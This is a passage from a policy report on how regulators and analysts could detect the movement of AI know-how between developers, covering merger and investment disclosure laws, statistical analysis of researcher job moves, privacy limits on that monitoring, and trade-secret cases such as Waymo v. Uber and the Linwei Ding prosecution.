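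Section 6 of the Clayton Act is a weaker obstacle than its wording suggests, because Congress wrote it mainly to protect trade unions from antitrust suits. The company that loses its team also sells legal rights. Inflection gave up its claims over the hiring, and Groq reportedly gave Nvidia permission to recruit its workforce. A court could treat such rights as assets without deciding that anyone owned the engineers, but no court has yet settled whether Section 7 covers such a deal.

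Wong's view needs some limit of this sort. If a person's skills counted as an asset worth what it costs to hire her, a single job offer as large as those Meta reportedly made in 2025 could exceed the $133.9 million threshold and require a merger filing. A test based on what the old employer receives would avoid this result.

Another reply is that the agencies can act without a new theory or a filing. Competition on the Merits points out that they can investigate unreported deals and sue after they close, as the FTC did over Meta's old acquisitions. It maintains that officials must have reviewed the largest AI hiring deals, but offers no documents as evidence. On this account, a buyer that avoids filing gains certainty that it can close, and the agencies face a more demanding standard in court. Judges who can see what happened after a deal tend to want proof of actual harm, whereas the agencies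 can challenge a proposed merger based on its likely effects.

This is a good answer to the claim that hiring deals are legally immune. It helps less with detection, because officials can investigate only the deals they know about. They could hardly miss a $20 billion deal with Groq, but they could easily overlook a start-up that quietly licenses its code and releases twelve specialists. A filing requirement is most useful for deals like this.

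Even a successful lawsuit might not show that the buyer learned anything. A company can violate Section 7 by crippling a rival, even if it then gives the rival's former staff no work. It can also gain valuable know-how from a weak competitor without breaking the law, as Microsoft may have done. Christopher Stanton, an economist at Harvard, told the panel that people who join through acquihires are about 25% more likely to leave each year than direct hires. He offered this as evidence against the idea that large firms hoard talent. It also means some of the know-how may soon move to another employer.

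### When a small foreign stake brings access to know-how

US foreign-investment screening comes closer to testing for capability. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, examines deals for risks to national security. Until 2018 it could generally review an investment only if a foreign buyer gained control of a US business. Congress then extended the committee's powers to smaller stakes in certain sensitive businesses, including those that develop "critical technologies". That category largely follows US export controls.

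Such a stake is covered, whatever its size, if it gives the foreign investor access to material non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in important decisions about the technology. For critical technologies, this means information that is not available to the public and is necessary to design, develop, test or make the technology. It can include processes and methods, but not financial performance figures. Cloud companies obtained or sought both weekly revenue figures and unpublished training methods from their partners. The revenue figures would fall outside the definition, but the training methods could fall within it if they concerned a controlled technology.

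For example, one foreign fund might buy 9% of such a developer and receive only annual accounts, while another buys 1% and attends a technical briefing every quarter. The access test applies only to the second fund, although the first would look more important on a list of shareholders.

A right of access is stronger evidence of a capability gain than a shareholding is, though it doesn't prove that anyone learned from the access. Outsiders usually can't see contract terms of this kind.

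CFIUS review does not cover many of the ways capability can move between AI developers. It applies to investments by foreigners, so Microsoft's rights at OpenAI would not trigger it, and a foreign company that only hires an American researcher makes no filing. Some AI know-how may also fall outside the list of critical technologies. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule.

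Only some investors have to notify CFIUS, mainly those that would need an export licence to receive the technology or in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. Others can choose to file, and CFIUS can open a review itself. The law keeps filings confidential, and the committee's public annual reports to Congress contain mostly totals. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi have invested in OpenAI, for example, but outsiders can't tell from either investment what technical information the investor may see.

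Investors can also avoid a review by giving up the rights that would trigger one. A contract that forbids technical briefings offers some protection, since staff who hold one anyway breach it, but it cannot reliably stop an investor's engineer from learning something in informal conversation.

Mondaq's *FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Premerger Form* reports that the agencies are considering whether companies should disclose in their HSR filings how they have complied with their CFIUS duties. This would help officials connect an investment with a later merger, but it would not help with hiring deals that require neither an HSR nor a CFIUS filing.

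### Britain, the European Union and Germany

Companies in the UK have no general duty to report a merger to the CMA. The CMA can investigate on its own initiative, and it considers whether a business has in substance continued under a new owner. Under the separate National Security and Investment Act, companies must notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of certain businesses in sensitive fields, including AI. The Act is unusually relevant to know-how because ministers can also examine the purchase or licensing of ideas, information and techniques, even when nobody buys shares. In 2022 they blocked a licence that would have let a Chinese company use vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester.

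The EU's Digital Markets Act requires "gatekeepers", the large platforms designated by the European Commission, to report planned mergers in the digital sector, even those too small for an ordinary review. According to McKee and Alhorr, the competition lawyer Lucy Chambers believes this includes acquihires. The deal must still count as a merger under EU law, which requires a lasting change of control over all or part of a company. Nvidia was not a gatekeeper when it made its deal with Groq.

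In 2024, the Commission considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection a merger in this sense. It could review the deal only if EU countries validly referred it, and seven countries withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court limited such referrals. The Commission has since overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). Although guidelines can change how the Commission judges a merger, they can't give it power to review deals the law doesn't cover.

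Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, examined the same deal and announced in November 2024 that hiring nearly all of Inflection's staff and licensing its technology could together amount to a merger. German law allows a review when the price exceeds €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany. Inflection did not have such operations, so the authority could not take the case further. That requirement has almost nothing to do with how much a start-up's engineers can teach Microsoft.

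### Frontier AI laws

Some laws require disclosure from AI developers directly, but California's focuses on models and their safety risks. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

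None of these duties requires a developer to report its shareholders, its technology licences or the people it hires from competitors. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but this doesn't cover transfers the company has agreed to. Even the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law in most respects. It also requires large developers to register with a state office and, it appears, to list their main owners. That would help officials notice a change in ownership, but Microsoft could have hired Inflection's staff without changing any entry. Neither state requires a developer to report that it has hired a competitor's team or gained access to its training methods.

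The table sets out the main duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Who must disclose | What | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US HSR Act | Parties to a covered purchase of shares or assets, generally above $133.9 million | The agreement, revenue by industry, managers' studies of the deal | Before closing, usually with a 30-day wait | No, apart from totals and notices that a wait has ended early |
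| US foreign-investment rules | Some foreign investors in sensitive businesses, and those businesses | The stake and the rights that come with it | At least 30 days before closing, if filing is mandatory | No, apart from annual statistics |
| UK merger law | Nobody in general; the CMA can demand documents | Whatever the CMA needs for its inquiry | Before or after closing | Yes, though the CMA removes confidential details from its decisions |
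| UK National Security and Investment Act | Buyers of more than 25% of certain AI businesses | The buyer, the target and the rights acquired | Before closing | Only a summary, if ministers block the deal or impose conditions |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Designated gatekeepers | Planned mergers in the digital sector | Before closing | An annual list, without business secrets |
| German merger law | Parties that meet the thresholds for revenue or price | The companies and the planned merger | Before closing | Basic details of current cases |
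| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers, with extra duties for the largest | Risk frameworks, model reports and safety incidents; no duty to report owners, licences or hires | On release of a model, after an incident and at regular intervals | Frameworks and model reports, yes; individual incident reports, generally no |
| New York's frontier AI law | Large frontier developers | Similar safety information and a registration that appears to cover main owners; no duty to report licences or hires | From January 1, 2027, with earlier registration | Frameworks, yes; access to ownership details is uncertain |

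## Tracking staff moves in public and commercial data

Neither merger law nor the new AI laws make a developer report whom it hires from a competitor, but the people it hires often announce the move themselves. Many engineers list their employers, job titles and dates of employment on public LinkedIn profiles. Data companies collect these profiles and sell the job histories to researchers and investors. An analyst can use these histories to count the people who moved from one developer to another, but not to find out what they taught their new colleagues.

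### From job histories to a network

Li and colleagues provide a good worked example of the method. They used the data company Revelio Labs' database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, and studied, between 2010 and 2022, listed companies headquartered in the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia.

They first labelled a job as AI-related if its title or description contained at least one term from a list of 213 they had written. The list includes "reinforcement learning" and "PyTorch", a software library for building neural networks, but also "semiconductor", "virtual reality" and "logistic regression", a statistical method that banks used long before anyone called it AI. The matching ignores capitalization, so "ML", meant to match machine learning, could also match a job for a laboratory technician who measures liquids in ml. Like Wang and colleagues' definition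 of AI workers, the label is therefore far too broad to pick out people who could help train a frontier model.

The researchers then looked for workers whose consecutive jobs were at different companies. They treated subsidiaries as part of their parent, so an engineer who goes from Google DeepMind to another part of Alphabet does not count as having moved. A move counts as an AI move if the job the person left was AI-related, whatever the new job is. This definition suits the study of capability transfer because the person gained the know-how in the old job.

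Counting these moves for each year produces a talent-flow network, a map with firms as points and the number of workers moving between them as weighted arrows. To measure a firm's position in the network, Li and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google originally developed to rank web pages:

PRᵢ = (1 − α)/N + α × Σⱼ PRⱼ × (wⱼᵢ / sⱼ)

Here N is the number of firms, wⱼᵢ is the number of workers who moved from firm j to firm i, sⱼ is the total number who left firm j for other firms in the network, and α is 0.85. The first term gives every firm the same small minimum score. The second divides most of each firm's score among the firms that hired its leavers, in proportion to how many each hired. Every score depends on the others, so a computer can start with equal scores and repeat the calculation until they stop changing.

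Suppose a firm with a score of 0.02 loses 40 AI workers and ten of them join company X. The move adds 0.85 × 0.02 × 10/40, or about 0.004, to X's score. If company Y hires ten of the 40 AI workers who left a firm with a score of 0.0005, its score rises by only about 0.0001. X gains forty times as much from the same number of hires because its recruits came from a firm that itself attracts people from important firms.

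A company can have a high PageRank without building good models. The American top ten in 2022 included Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but also Walmart and General Motors. In Europe, the consulting firms Accenture and Capgemini ranked first and second. These companies employ many people who use AI, and workers pass through them in large numbers.

### Concentrated hiring with changing leaders

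AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. Li and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if every firm receives the same number of workers and close to one if a single firm receives nearly all of them. Among firms that received any AI workers, the coefficient rose from 0.602 to 0.785, and the top tenth's share of the moves rose from 55.8% to 73.0%. Other hiring was more concentrated throughout, but its coefficient stayed close to 0.885.

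Some of the increase may come from the small numbers in the early years. When most firms hire one or two AI workers, there is little room for inequality. In Southeast Asia in 2010, for example, only eight firms hired any, and each hired the same number, so the data show perfect equality. A separate analysis gives some evidence that large recruiters do have an advantage. An exponent of 1 would mean that firms with twice as many past hires attracted twice as many new ones. For AI workers in the United States, the exponent was 1.046, so twice the past hires went with about 2.07 times the new ones. For other workers, it was slightly below 1.

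The central firms in AI hiring also changed more often than those in other hiring. Li and colleagues defined the core as the top tenth of firms by PageRank. In an average year, 72.6% of the American AI core stayed in the core, against 90.5% for other workers. In Southeast Asia the AI figure was only 32.0%. They conclude that outside firms can still enter the core. If so, today's leading recruiters may not lead in five years. But a firm with AI staff received on average only 1.65 AI workers a year, compared with 156 others. With numbers this small, one or two hires can shift a firm's rank, so part of the turnover in the core is probably noise.

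### Network position and company value

Li and colleagues' main result is that a firm whose PageRank rose by one standard deviation had an enterprise value about 2.3% higher the following year. Enterprise value is roughly the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. The estimate accounts for each firm's assets, cash and numbers of AI and other staff, and uses 20,413 yearly observations of 3,329 firms.

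The researchers picked out firms that climbed the network unusually fast between 2013 and 2019, and matched 139 of them with firms in the same market and industry that had followed a similar path but never made such a jump. The firms that jumped were worth about 10% more than their matches over the jump year and the following five years. Their revenue also rose by about 9%, but the evidence that they earned larger profits was weak.

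The jumps raised firms' positions by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. At 2.3% per standard deviation, that should go with about 1% more value, only a tenth of what the matched comparison found. The rest presumably came from other changes at the same time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the jumps accompanied a broader expansion, in which the firms also hired more AI workers and sold more. A company with good prospects will attract both investors and engineers, even if the engineers bring nothing useful from their old employers.

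The main estimate also weakens under some checks. It held up when the researchers changed which industries, countries and firm sizes they included, but when they accounted for each firm's earlier value, it fell from 1.7% to 1.2% and became statistically uncertain. For 2018 to 2022 alone it was 0.7%, with a margin of error that easily includes zero, although the difference from earlier years could be chance. In the full model, firms with more AI staff were worth slightly less, other things being equal, which is odd if the model is measuring AI capability.

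Even a very solid link with market value would reveal little about frontier developers. The analysis stops in 2022 because the data on later moves were less complete. It includes only listed companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, and would exclude Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff even if the data ran to 2024. It also drops moves between firms based in different markets, such as from Alphabet to Siemens. The study is useful for detection mainly because of its method, which an analyst could apply to better data on a few dozen developers.

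### Moves among frontier developers in 2025 and 2026

Commercial firms have published more recent figures on the developers themselves. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

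SignalFire took its retention figures from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. It could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of Meta because both share a company page. The firm also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it uses the same data to help its portfolio companies recruit.

A ratio of 8 to 1 could come from eight moves in one direction and one in the other, or from 800 and 100. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, lists Anthropic's main sources of recruits as Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks, in that order. OpenAI isn't on the list, so the flow from OpenAI to Anthropic can be very one-sided and still be small beside the flow from Google. A lopsided ratio can also reflect a difference in company size. If a company with 3,000 engineers and one with 1,000 each lose 1% of their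 engineers to the other, the ratio is 3 to 1, even though engineers at both are equally likely to make the move.

SignalFire's next annual report (2026) did not update these flows, but it found that 9.2% of staff at six frontier developers worked in human resources and recruiting, and another 5.1% in finance. A count of everyone who changes employer will therefore include many people who could not help train a model.

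Zeki Data, a British company, avoids this problem by tracking only research and advanced engineering staff. It followed 20,900 such people at ten companies and gave the results to Fortune, which published them in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These are probably the most useful recent figures for detecting transfer because they show both the source and the destination, but they can't be converted to head counts without the number of people who left.

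Zeki also reported that DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. These ratios depend heavily on growth, so two developers that each lose 5% of their original staff in a year can have very different ones. A developer that grew from 1,000 to 2,000 people while 50 left would have hired 1,050, a ratio of 21 to 1. One that grew from 5,000 to 5,250 while 250 left would have hired 500, a ratio of 2 to 1.

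The number of language-model and multimodal specialists at DeepMind may have risen, even though Zeki reported a net loss because they made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. If two people joined for each one who left, then for every 100 leavers DeepMind lost about 19 such specialists and gained about 31, though their share of the staff may still have fallen.

Zeki's sample leaves out managers and executives, so it could exclude senior researchers who run teams. Nolan notes that the sample may also undercount staff because it relies on public information. Zeki has a reason to present staff moves as important, because it uses its data to predict how innovative companies will be, according to Zeki Data's press release *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025).

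The two firms' figures for Meta differ somewhat. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports SignalFire's estimate that, over the previous year, two engineers joined Meta for each one who left. Zeki's ratio for 2025 was three to one. The periods differ, and Zeki counted a narrower group, so both could be right.

Counts based on news reports are much less stable. Keenable, a service that automatically writes reports from web sources, produced two reports on moves between frontier developers from January 2025 to August 27, 2026. *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026) lists 51 moves, while *The talent war runs one way* (2026) found 14 and concluded that researchers were mainly going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Journalists also cover famous people more than useful ones, so even a complete list of their reports would miss most engineers.

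All these sources can be late to show a move. Fortune (2025) reported that developers were using strict non-competes to keep elite researchers. A researcher waiting for a non-compete to end may keep listing her old employer on her profile for months, or stop updating it, so recent figures will tend to miss such departures.

### A test for unusual flows

An analyst who wants to detect a planned transfer needs to know whether a burst of moves is larger than chance would produce. The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently at a steady average rate. If developer B hires λ people a month from developer A on average, the chance of at least k in one month is

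P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!, summed over n from 0 to k − 1.

With one expected move a month, the chance of eight or more is 0.0000102, or about 1 in 98,000.

The answer depends on having the right expected number. Li and colleagues calculated one for moves between industries. They took the number of AI workers leaving an industry and divided it among destinations in the same proportions as that industry's other leavers. They then expressed the gap between the observed number O and the expected number E as

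(O − E) / √E.

The same approach works for developers. If A usually loses about 20 researchers a month and B usually hires 5% of them, the expected number of moves from A to B, E, is 1. If eight researchers move to B in a month, the result is 7. When the expected number of independent moves is large, a value of 7 would arise by chance less than once in a hundred billion months. It is much more likely to arise by chance when the expected number is only 1, so the analyst should use the exact Poisson calculation. Li and colleagues present their values as descriptions, not as statistical tests.

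The expected number can also go out of date. According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. If B doubles its hiring and the expected number becomes two, the chance of eight moves in a month rises to about 1 in 900, over a hundred times what it was. A short history also makes the expected number uncertain, because twelve moves in the past year are compatible with a true average of about 0.5 to 1.75 a month.

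A bigger problem is that colleagues often leave together, while the Poisson calculation assumes that each person decides independently. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, took about 20 former OpenAI employees with her to her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. In January 2026, the start-up's technology chief and another co-founder returned to OpenAI. Within days, Fortune (2026) cited reports that at least two more researchers were leaving, one for OpenAI. That summer, two researchers who had worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, followed their colleague John Jumper to Anthropic.

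Suppose that people always move from A to B in groups of four, and that a group moves once every four months on average. The expected number is still one person a month. But eight people now need only two groups in the same month, and the chance of at least two is

1 − e^(−0.25) × (1 + 0.25) = 0.026,

or about 1 in 38. The same eight moves are about 2,600 times more likely than the simple test suggests. An analyst can check for this by comparing the variance of past monthly counts with their average. The two are equal for independent moves, while in this example the variance is four times the average.

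Testing many pairs of developers creates further false alarms. Ten developers form 90 pairs, because moves from A to B and from B to A count separately, so testing every pair monthly means 1,080 tests a year. The table shows how many alarms would arise by chance if every pair averaged one move a month and people moved independently.

| Moves needed to raise an alarm | Chance for one pair in one month | Expected false alarms a year across 90 pairs |
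|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 1 in 53 | About 20 |
| 5 or more | 1 in 270 | About 4 |
| 6 or more | 1 in 1,700 | 0.6 |
| 7 or more | 1 in 12,000 | 0.09 |
| 8 or more | 1 in 98,000 | 0.01 |

One simple correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, each test would need a probability below 0.05/1,080, or about 1 in 22,000. The smallest count that meets this threshold is eight moves. An alarm set at eight would go off by chance about once in 90 years if people moved independently, but about 29 times a year if they moved in the groups of four described above.

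Counting each group as one event would make the statistics more reliable, but a whole team would then count no more than a single recruit. The test is better used to choose which cases to check for signs of a team transfer, such as the old employer's consent. Many ordinary events also make people leave at the same time, including a cancelled project, a quarrel among founders or a share vesting date.

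No threshold will catch a single engineer who brings the one method a well-equipped rival lacks. Her move looks like every other hire.

### Papers, patents, contributor lists and visas

Analysts can rarely tell from a job title what someone worked on, so they need other evidence of what a recruit is likely to know. Many developers call most of their technical employees "member of technical staff", whether those employees design training methods or maintain the payment system.

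| Source | Usual delay | Who appears in it | What it reveals about a person's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional profiles | Days to months, or never | Most technical staff, except those who hide or neglect their profiles | Employer and title; sometimes a short description |
| Research papers | Months to years after the work | People whose employers let them publish | The topic in detail, though not always each author's part |
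| Patents | About 18 months from filing | Named inventors of things worth patenting | A precise account of one invention |
| Model contributor lists | Days after a model's release | Everyone the developer chooses to credit | Sometimes the team or task; sometimes only a name |
| US work-visa applications | Up to a few months | Jobs for which employers sought certain foreign workers | Employer, job title, place and pay, without the worker's name |
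| Job advertisements | None | Nobody; they describe vacancies | Work that the developer plans to do |

Contributor lists, when developers publish them, are the best public source on who did what. OpenAI's 2023 list for GPT-4 grouped people under headings such as pretraining, vision and deployment. If three people from the pretraining list join a competitor, an analyst has much more reason to expect a transfer of training know-how than if she knew only that three engineers had moved. Lists for other models give hundreds of names in alphabetical order, which confirms little more than that those people took part.

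Research papers are becoming less useful. Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI, partly to stop competitors from benefiting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, also reports that frontier developers are disclosing less.

Authorship can also give an outdated picture of what someone knows. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind. According to the Financial Times, DeepMind had reassigned most of the paper's authors in the year to July 2026, many of them to projects related to Gemini, its main language model. A recruit known for AlphaFold could therefore be more valuable for what she had recently learned about training language models than for her expertise in proteins. A profile that lists only "research scientist,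 Google DeepMind" would show neither kind of expertise.

Visa records cover some people who have no public profile. The US Labor Department publishes quarterly data on employers' applications to hire workers on the H-1B, a common visa for skilled foreign staff. An application can show that a worker is changing employer, but it does not identify the employer she is leaving or prove that she took the job. The data are better for checking how fast a developer is hiring than for tracing its recruits.

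The research organisation Epoch AI studied developers' job advertisements and found clues to products that OpenAI and DeepMind were planning. Advertisements can also help an analyst interpret a burst of hires. If a company advertises for robotics engineers and then recruits eight of them from one competitor, it has probably been looking for specialists in a small field. A private arrangement is somewhat more likely if the company never advertised the project, though companies often approach researchers directly.

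Combining several sources gives a better picture than using any one of them, but records are easy to mismatch. Common names, name changes and different spellings of Chinese or Korean names can lead to two people's records being merged or one person's being split. In a test where eight moves count as extraordinary, a few such errors could determine the result.

### Privacy

Tracking AI developers through their staff means monitoring individuals, most of whom have done nothing except change jobs. SignalFire says it tracks more than 650 million people. Keenable's longer report, which software compiled at one user's request, named 51 researchers along with their old and new employers. Few people who filled in a LinkedIn profile to find work expected it to be used this way.

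In the EU and the UK, data-protection rules cover personal information even if the person has made it public, so an organisation needs a lawful basis for using it and normally has to tell the people concerned. California's privacy law largely exempts information that people have made public themselves. Websites' own terms may also restrict collection. In 2022, a US appeals court found that the data company hiQ probably did not break federal anti-hacking law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but a lower court then held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

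Publishing only totals protects people less well here than in a large industry. Statistical agencies often withhold any figure that describes fewer than about ten people, and that rule would hide the eight moves in the example above. The details most informative about capability, such as which training team someone belonged to, also make that person easiest to identify. An analyst can reduce the harm by showing names only to people who need them, deleting the names once the groups have been counted, and publishing results by company and quarter.

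The greatest risk to individuals comes from treating an alarm as an accusation. A test on monthly counts cannot show that anyone took confidential information. Researchers with foreign passports would be especially exposed if officials used such a system to look for leaks to other countries, because suspicion could affect their visas as well as their jobs. Engineers who learn that an updated profile may bring an investigation can also easily stop updating theirs, and the data would then get worse first for the people whose moves matter most.

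## Evidence from company records, lawsuits and audits

Public profiles can show that eight researchers left one developer for another. The employers have far more revealing records. The former employer can check which files the researchers opened before they resigned, and the new employer can check what they worked on after they arrived. Outsiders normally see such records only when a dispute reaches court, and even then the records contain much more evidence about files than about what the researchers remember.

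### What each company can see

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and download logs | Old employer | Which files someone opened, copied or uploaded, and when | Photographs of a screen; copying that looks like normal work |
| Exit interview and signed certificate | Old employer | Where she says she is going; her promise to return everything | Anything she chooses not to mention |
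| Project assignments | Each company, for its own period | What she had reason to know; whether her new job calls for it | What she tells colleagues on other teams |
| Code history: a dated log of each change to a program and its author | New employer | Whether copied code entered the program | Code that someone rewrote from memory |
| Experiment records | New employer | Which methods a team tried, and in what order | Why it left a method out |
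| New recruit's declaration | New employer | That the company warned her and she said she had brought nothing confidential | Whether that was true |

Neither the old employer nor the new one can follow the whole transfer. The old employer may notice that an engineer who usually opens 40 design files a week copied 4,000 in the week she accepted another job, but it can't see what she does with them later. The new employer can, but it may prefer not to look, because its legal liability often depends on whether it knew, or had reason to know, that a recruit had brought stolen information, and searching her laptop could create evidence against it.

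These records don't show what a person remembers. If a recruit steers her new team away from a method that failed at her old firm, the old employer's log may show that she opened a report on it, among thousands of other files. The new employer's records will contain no experiment with that method, but that would also be true if nobody there had thought of it.

### What a claimant has to prove

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main US law for these disputes, protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A claimant must also show that the other side acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent (OpenAI, *Notice of Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). If the secret came through someone else, such as a recruit, the claimant must also show that the other side knew or had reason to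 know that this person had no right to pass it on.

Trade secret law does not protect general skill. The settings that kept a particular training run stable could be a trade secret, but the ability to choose good settings belongs to the engineer. xAI and OpenAI have argued over a similar distinction in xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI. xAI said that one of its former finance executives regarded its data-centre operations as its "secret sauce". OpenAI answered that he had used the phrase about the data-centre team, and that people are not a trade secret. If he was right about the team, trade secret law does not protect the most valuable know-how xAI could lose.

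US law also makes it hard to act against someone who has only memorised a secret. The federal Act does not let a court bar someone from a job merely because of what she knows. Courts in some states accept the theory of "inevitable disclosure", which holds that someone whose new job is similar enough to her old one will inevitably use her old employer's secrets. California's courts reject the theory because it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

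Proving that a company used a secret is also difficult. Claimants usually have to sue before they can inspect the other side's systems, so courts accept indirect signs. In one case that Beck Reed Riden describes, a competitor's program contained the same odd bugs as Autodesk's design software. In another, a start-up called AllRide demonstrated advanced self-driving only ten weeks after an employee left its rival WeRide. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time, and the judge found this persuasive enough to grant a preliminary injunction.

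This reasoning works less well for AI models. All the leading developers improve quickly, so a sudden gain is not very suspicious. A developer's own engineers often can't explain which part of a model's training produced a given ability, and an outsider is even less likely to trace it to a stolen file.

### Waymo and Uber

In the best-known case of this kind, Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, sued Uber in February 2017. Waymo alleged that its engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before he resigned in January 2016. He then founded Otto, a start-up that Uber bought later that year. Waymo had become suspicious partly because a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board.

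The evidence came from Waymo's download logs and from a report by investigators Uber had hired to examine Levandowski's devices before it bought Otto. Uber fought unsuccessfully to keep the report out of the case. In May 2017 Judge William Alsup found, provisionally, that Uber knew or should have known that Levandowski had the files, and that some information from them had seeped into Uber's work on lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Waymo had not found the files themselves on Uber's systems.

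Waymo and Uber settled on the fifth day of their trial, in February 2018, so no jury decided whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. Uber's chief executive said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached the company. The most informative evidence about use came in November 2019, when Uber told investors that an independent software expert had made adverse findings about some functions of its self-driving software, and that it might have to license technology or change its designs.

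Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one document, which tracked the project's progress and included notes on technical problems the team had faced. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

The US prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, produced much stronger evidence that he took files than that anyone benefited from them. Google hired Ding in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them and the software that coordinates thousands of them. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000.

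Google had the relevant network records throughout that year, but it did not discover the uploads until Ding resigned in December 2023, according to the original indictment. Prosecutors said he pasted text into a notes program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. They also said he signed a statement earlier that December declaring that he had deleted any confidential information he possessed.

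Prosecutors presented evidence that Linwei Ding, while still at Google, helped one Chinese company, Rongshu, seek investors and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform that read, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that Ding had an intern use Ding's Google identity card so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China.

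In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, as the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven economic espionage convictions in August. He found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding had applied to a government-backed talent programme, but only later in 2023, after the uploads.

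The seven theft convictions stand, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He thought the standard range of zero to six months understated the seriousness of the crime. That range depends heavily on financial loss, so it suggests prosecutors had not established a large one.

In October the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions are government decisions, so they don't add a court finding that those entities used the files. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

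A theft conviction requires proof that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to benefit, but not proof that anyone benefited. The jury could convict Ding without deciding whether Zhisuan had built, or could have built, a computing system with Google's designs. The case is therefore strong evidence that confidential files left Google, but it provides little evidence that a Chinese company gained capability.

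### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI accused him of taking trade secrets about its Grok chatbot and said he had admitted this in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The day before the suit, the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room and seized phones and computers. Li later refused to answer many of xAI's questions because his answers could have helped prosecutors.

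On September 2 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). It required Li to hand over his devices and passwords for a forensic search and list everywhere he had stored xAI's information. It also barred him from doing any generative AI work for a competitor, or discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI, until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. An examiner can confirm that files have been deleted from a laptop, but can't verify what Li still remembers.

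The order is weaker evidence of theft than it may seem. Lin found enough evidence for temporary relief, but Li's lawyer had already conceded that Lin would issue such an order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). No final ruling on xAI's claims against Li appears to be public.

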